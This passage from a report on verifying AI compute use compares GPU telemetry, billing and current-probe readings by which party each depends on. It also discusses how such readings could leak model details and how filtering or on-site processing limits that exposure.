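|---|---|
| NVML and DCGM | The GPU's firmware and the host's driver |
| Reported MFU and an estimate from model size | The developer's figures for parameters and tokens |
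| Billing and network records | The cloud provider, which may also be the developer |
| Current probes on many GPUs | The verifier's equipment and the security of the site |
| A GPU's power reading and the electricity company's meter | Very little |

Suppose each of two readings has a 20% chance of missing a violation. If they are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. If a fault in a shared component also has a 10% chance of making both useless, the chance of missing the violation rises to 13.6% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04). A third such reading that depends on the same component lowers it only to 10.7%. A less accurate reading from a separate source can therefore be more useful than another counter on the same chip.

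Contradictions also have innocent causes. For example, the NVIDIA job that reported about twice the utilisation its counters showed was calculating utilisation with a faulty formula. The verifier has to allow for such errors before treating a discrepancy as suspicious.

### What the readings reveal

Operators will resist monitoring that exposes their trade secrets. NVML readings contain no model weights, training data or program code, which Rahman and Tajdari present as a major advantage. But the readings still show when a company's chips are busy and how much memory its programs use. A rival could estimate from them how heavily a service is used or infer an upper bound on a model's size.

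More detailed readings can reveal much more. WAVE's kernel counters, for example, contain enough information to check claims about a model's size. Rahman and Tajdari also cite 2022 research in which Maia and colleagues worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable, the same field that a current probe senses. Gargiulo and Kulp cite further studies that recovered architectures, and in some cases weights, from physical signals such as electromagnetic emissions.

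A lower sampling rate would limit this exposure, and Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier loses little accuracy at lower rates. An electronic filter in front of the recorder could keep the higher frequencies from being stored, and the operator could inspect the filter without trusting the verifier's software.

Some information about the architecture may remain at low frequencies. In the earlier example of a 40-layer model, the pattern in the current repeats 200 times per second as the GPU moves from layer to layer. Someone who can identify that rate and the length of the forward pass can estimate the number of layers. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson tested how much of a model's structure can be recovered from the slower recordings that their classifiers need.

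Processing the signal on site would reveal even less, because the recorder could keep the raw signal and send out only a yes-or-no answer. One answer every five seconds comes to about 2 kilobytes per day. As a compromise, the recorder could send the features that Kimpson's detector computes, but it is unknown whether they also reveal something about the model.

On-site processing brings back the need for attestation, because the verifier has to know that the recorder runs the approved classifier, and the operator has to know that the recorder sends only the verdict. The two sides could store the raw signal on site under a joint seal and open it only to investigate an alarm. O'Gara and colleagues want rules on who may access such information and how they may use it, since a technical limit on one device doesn't prevent misuse of the data that leaves it.
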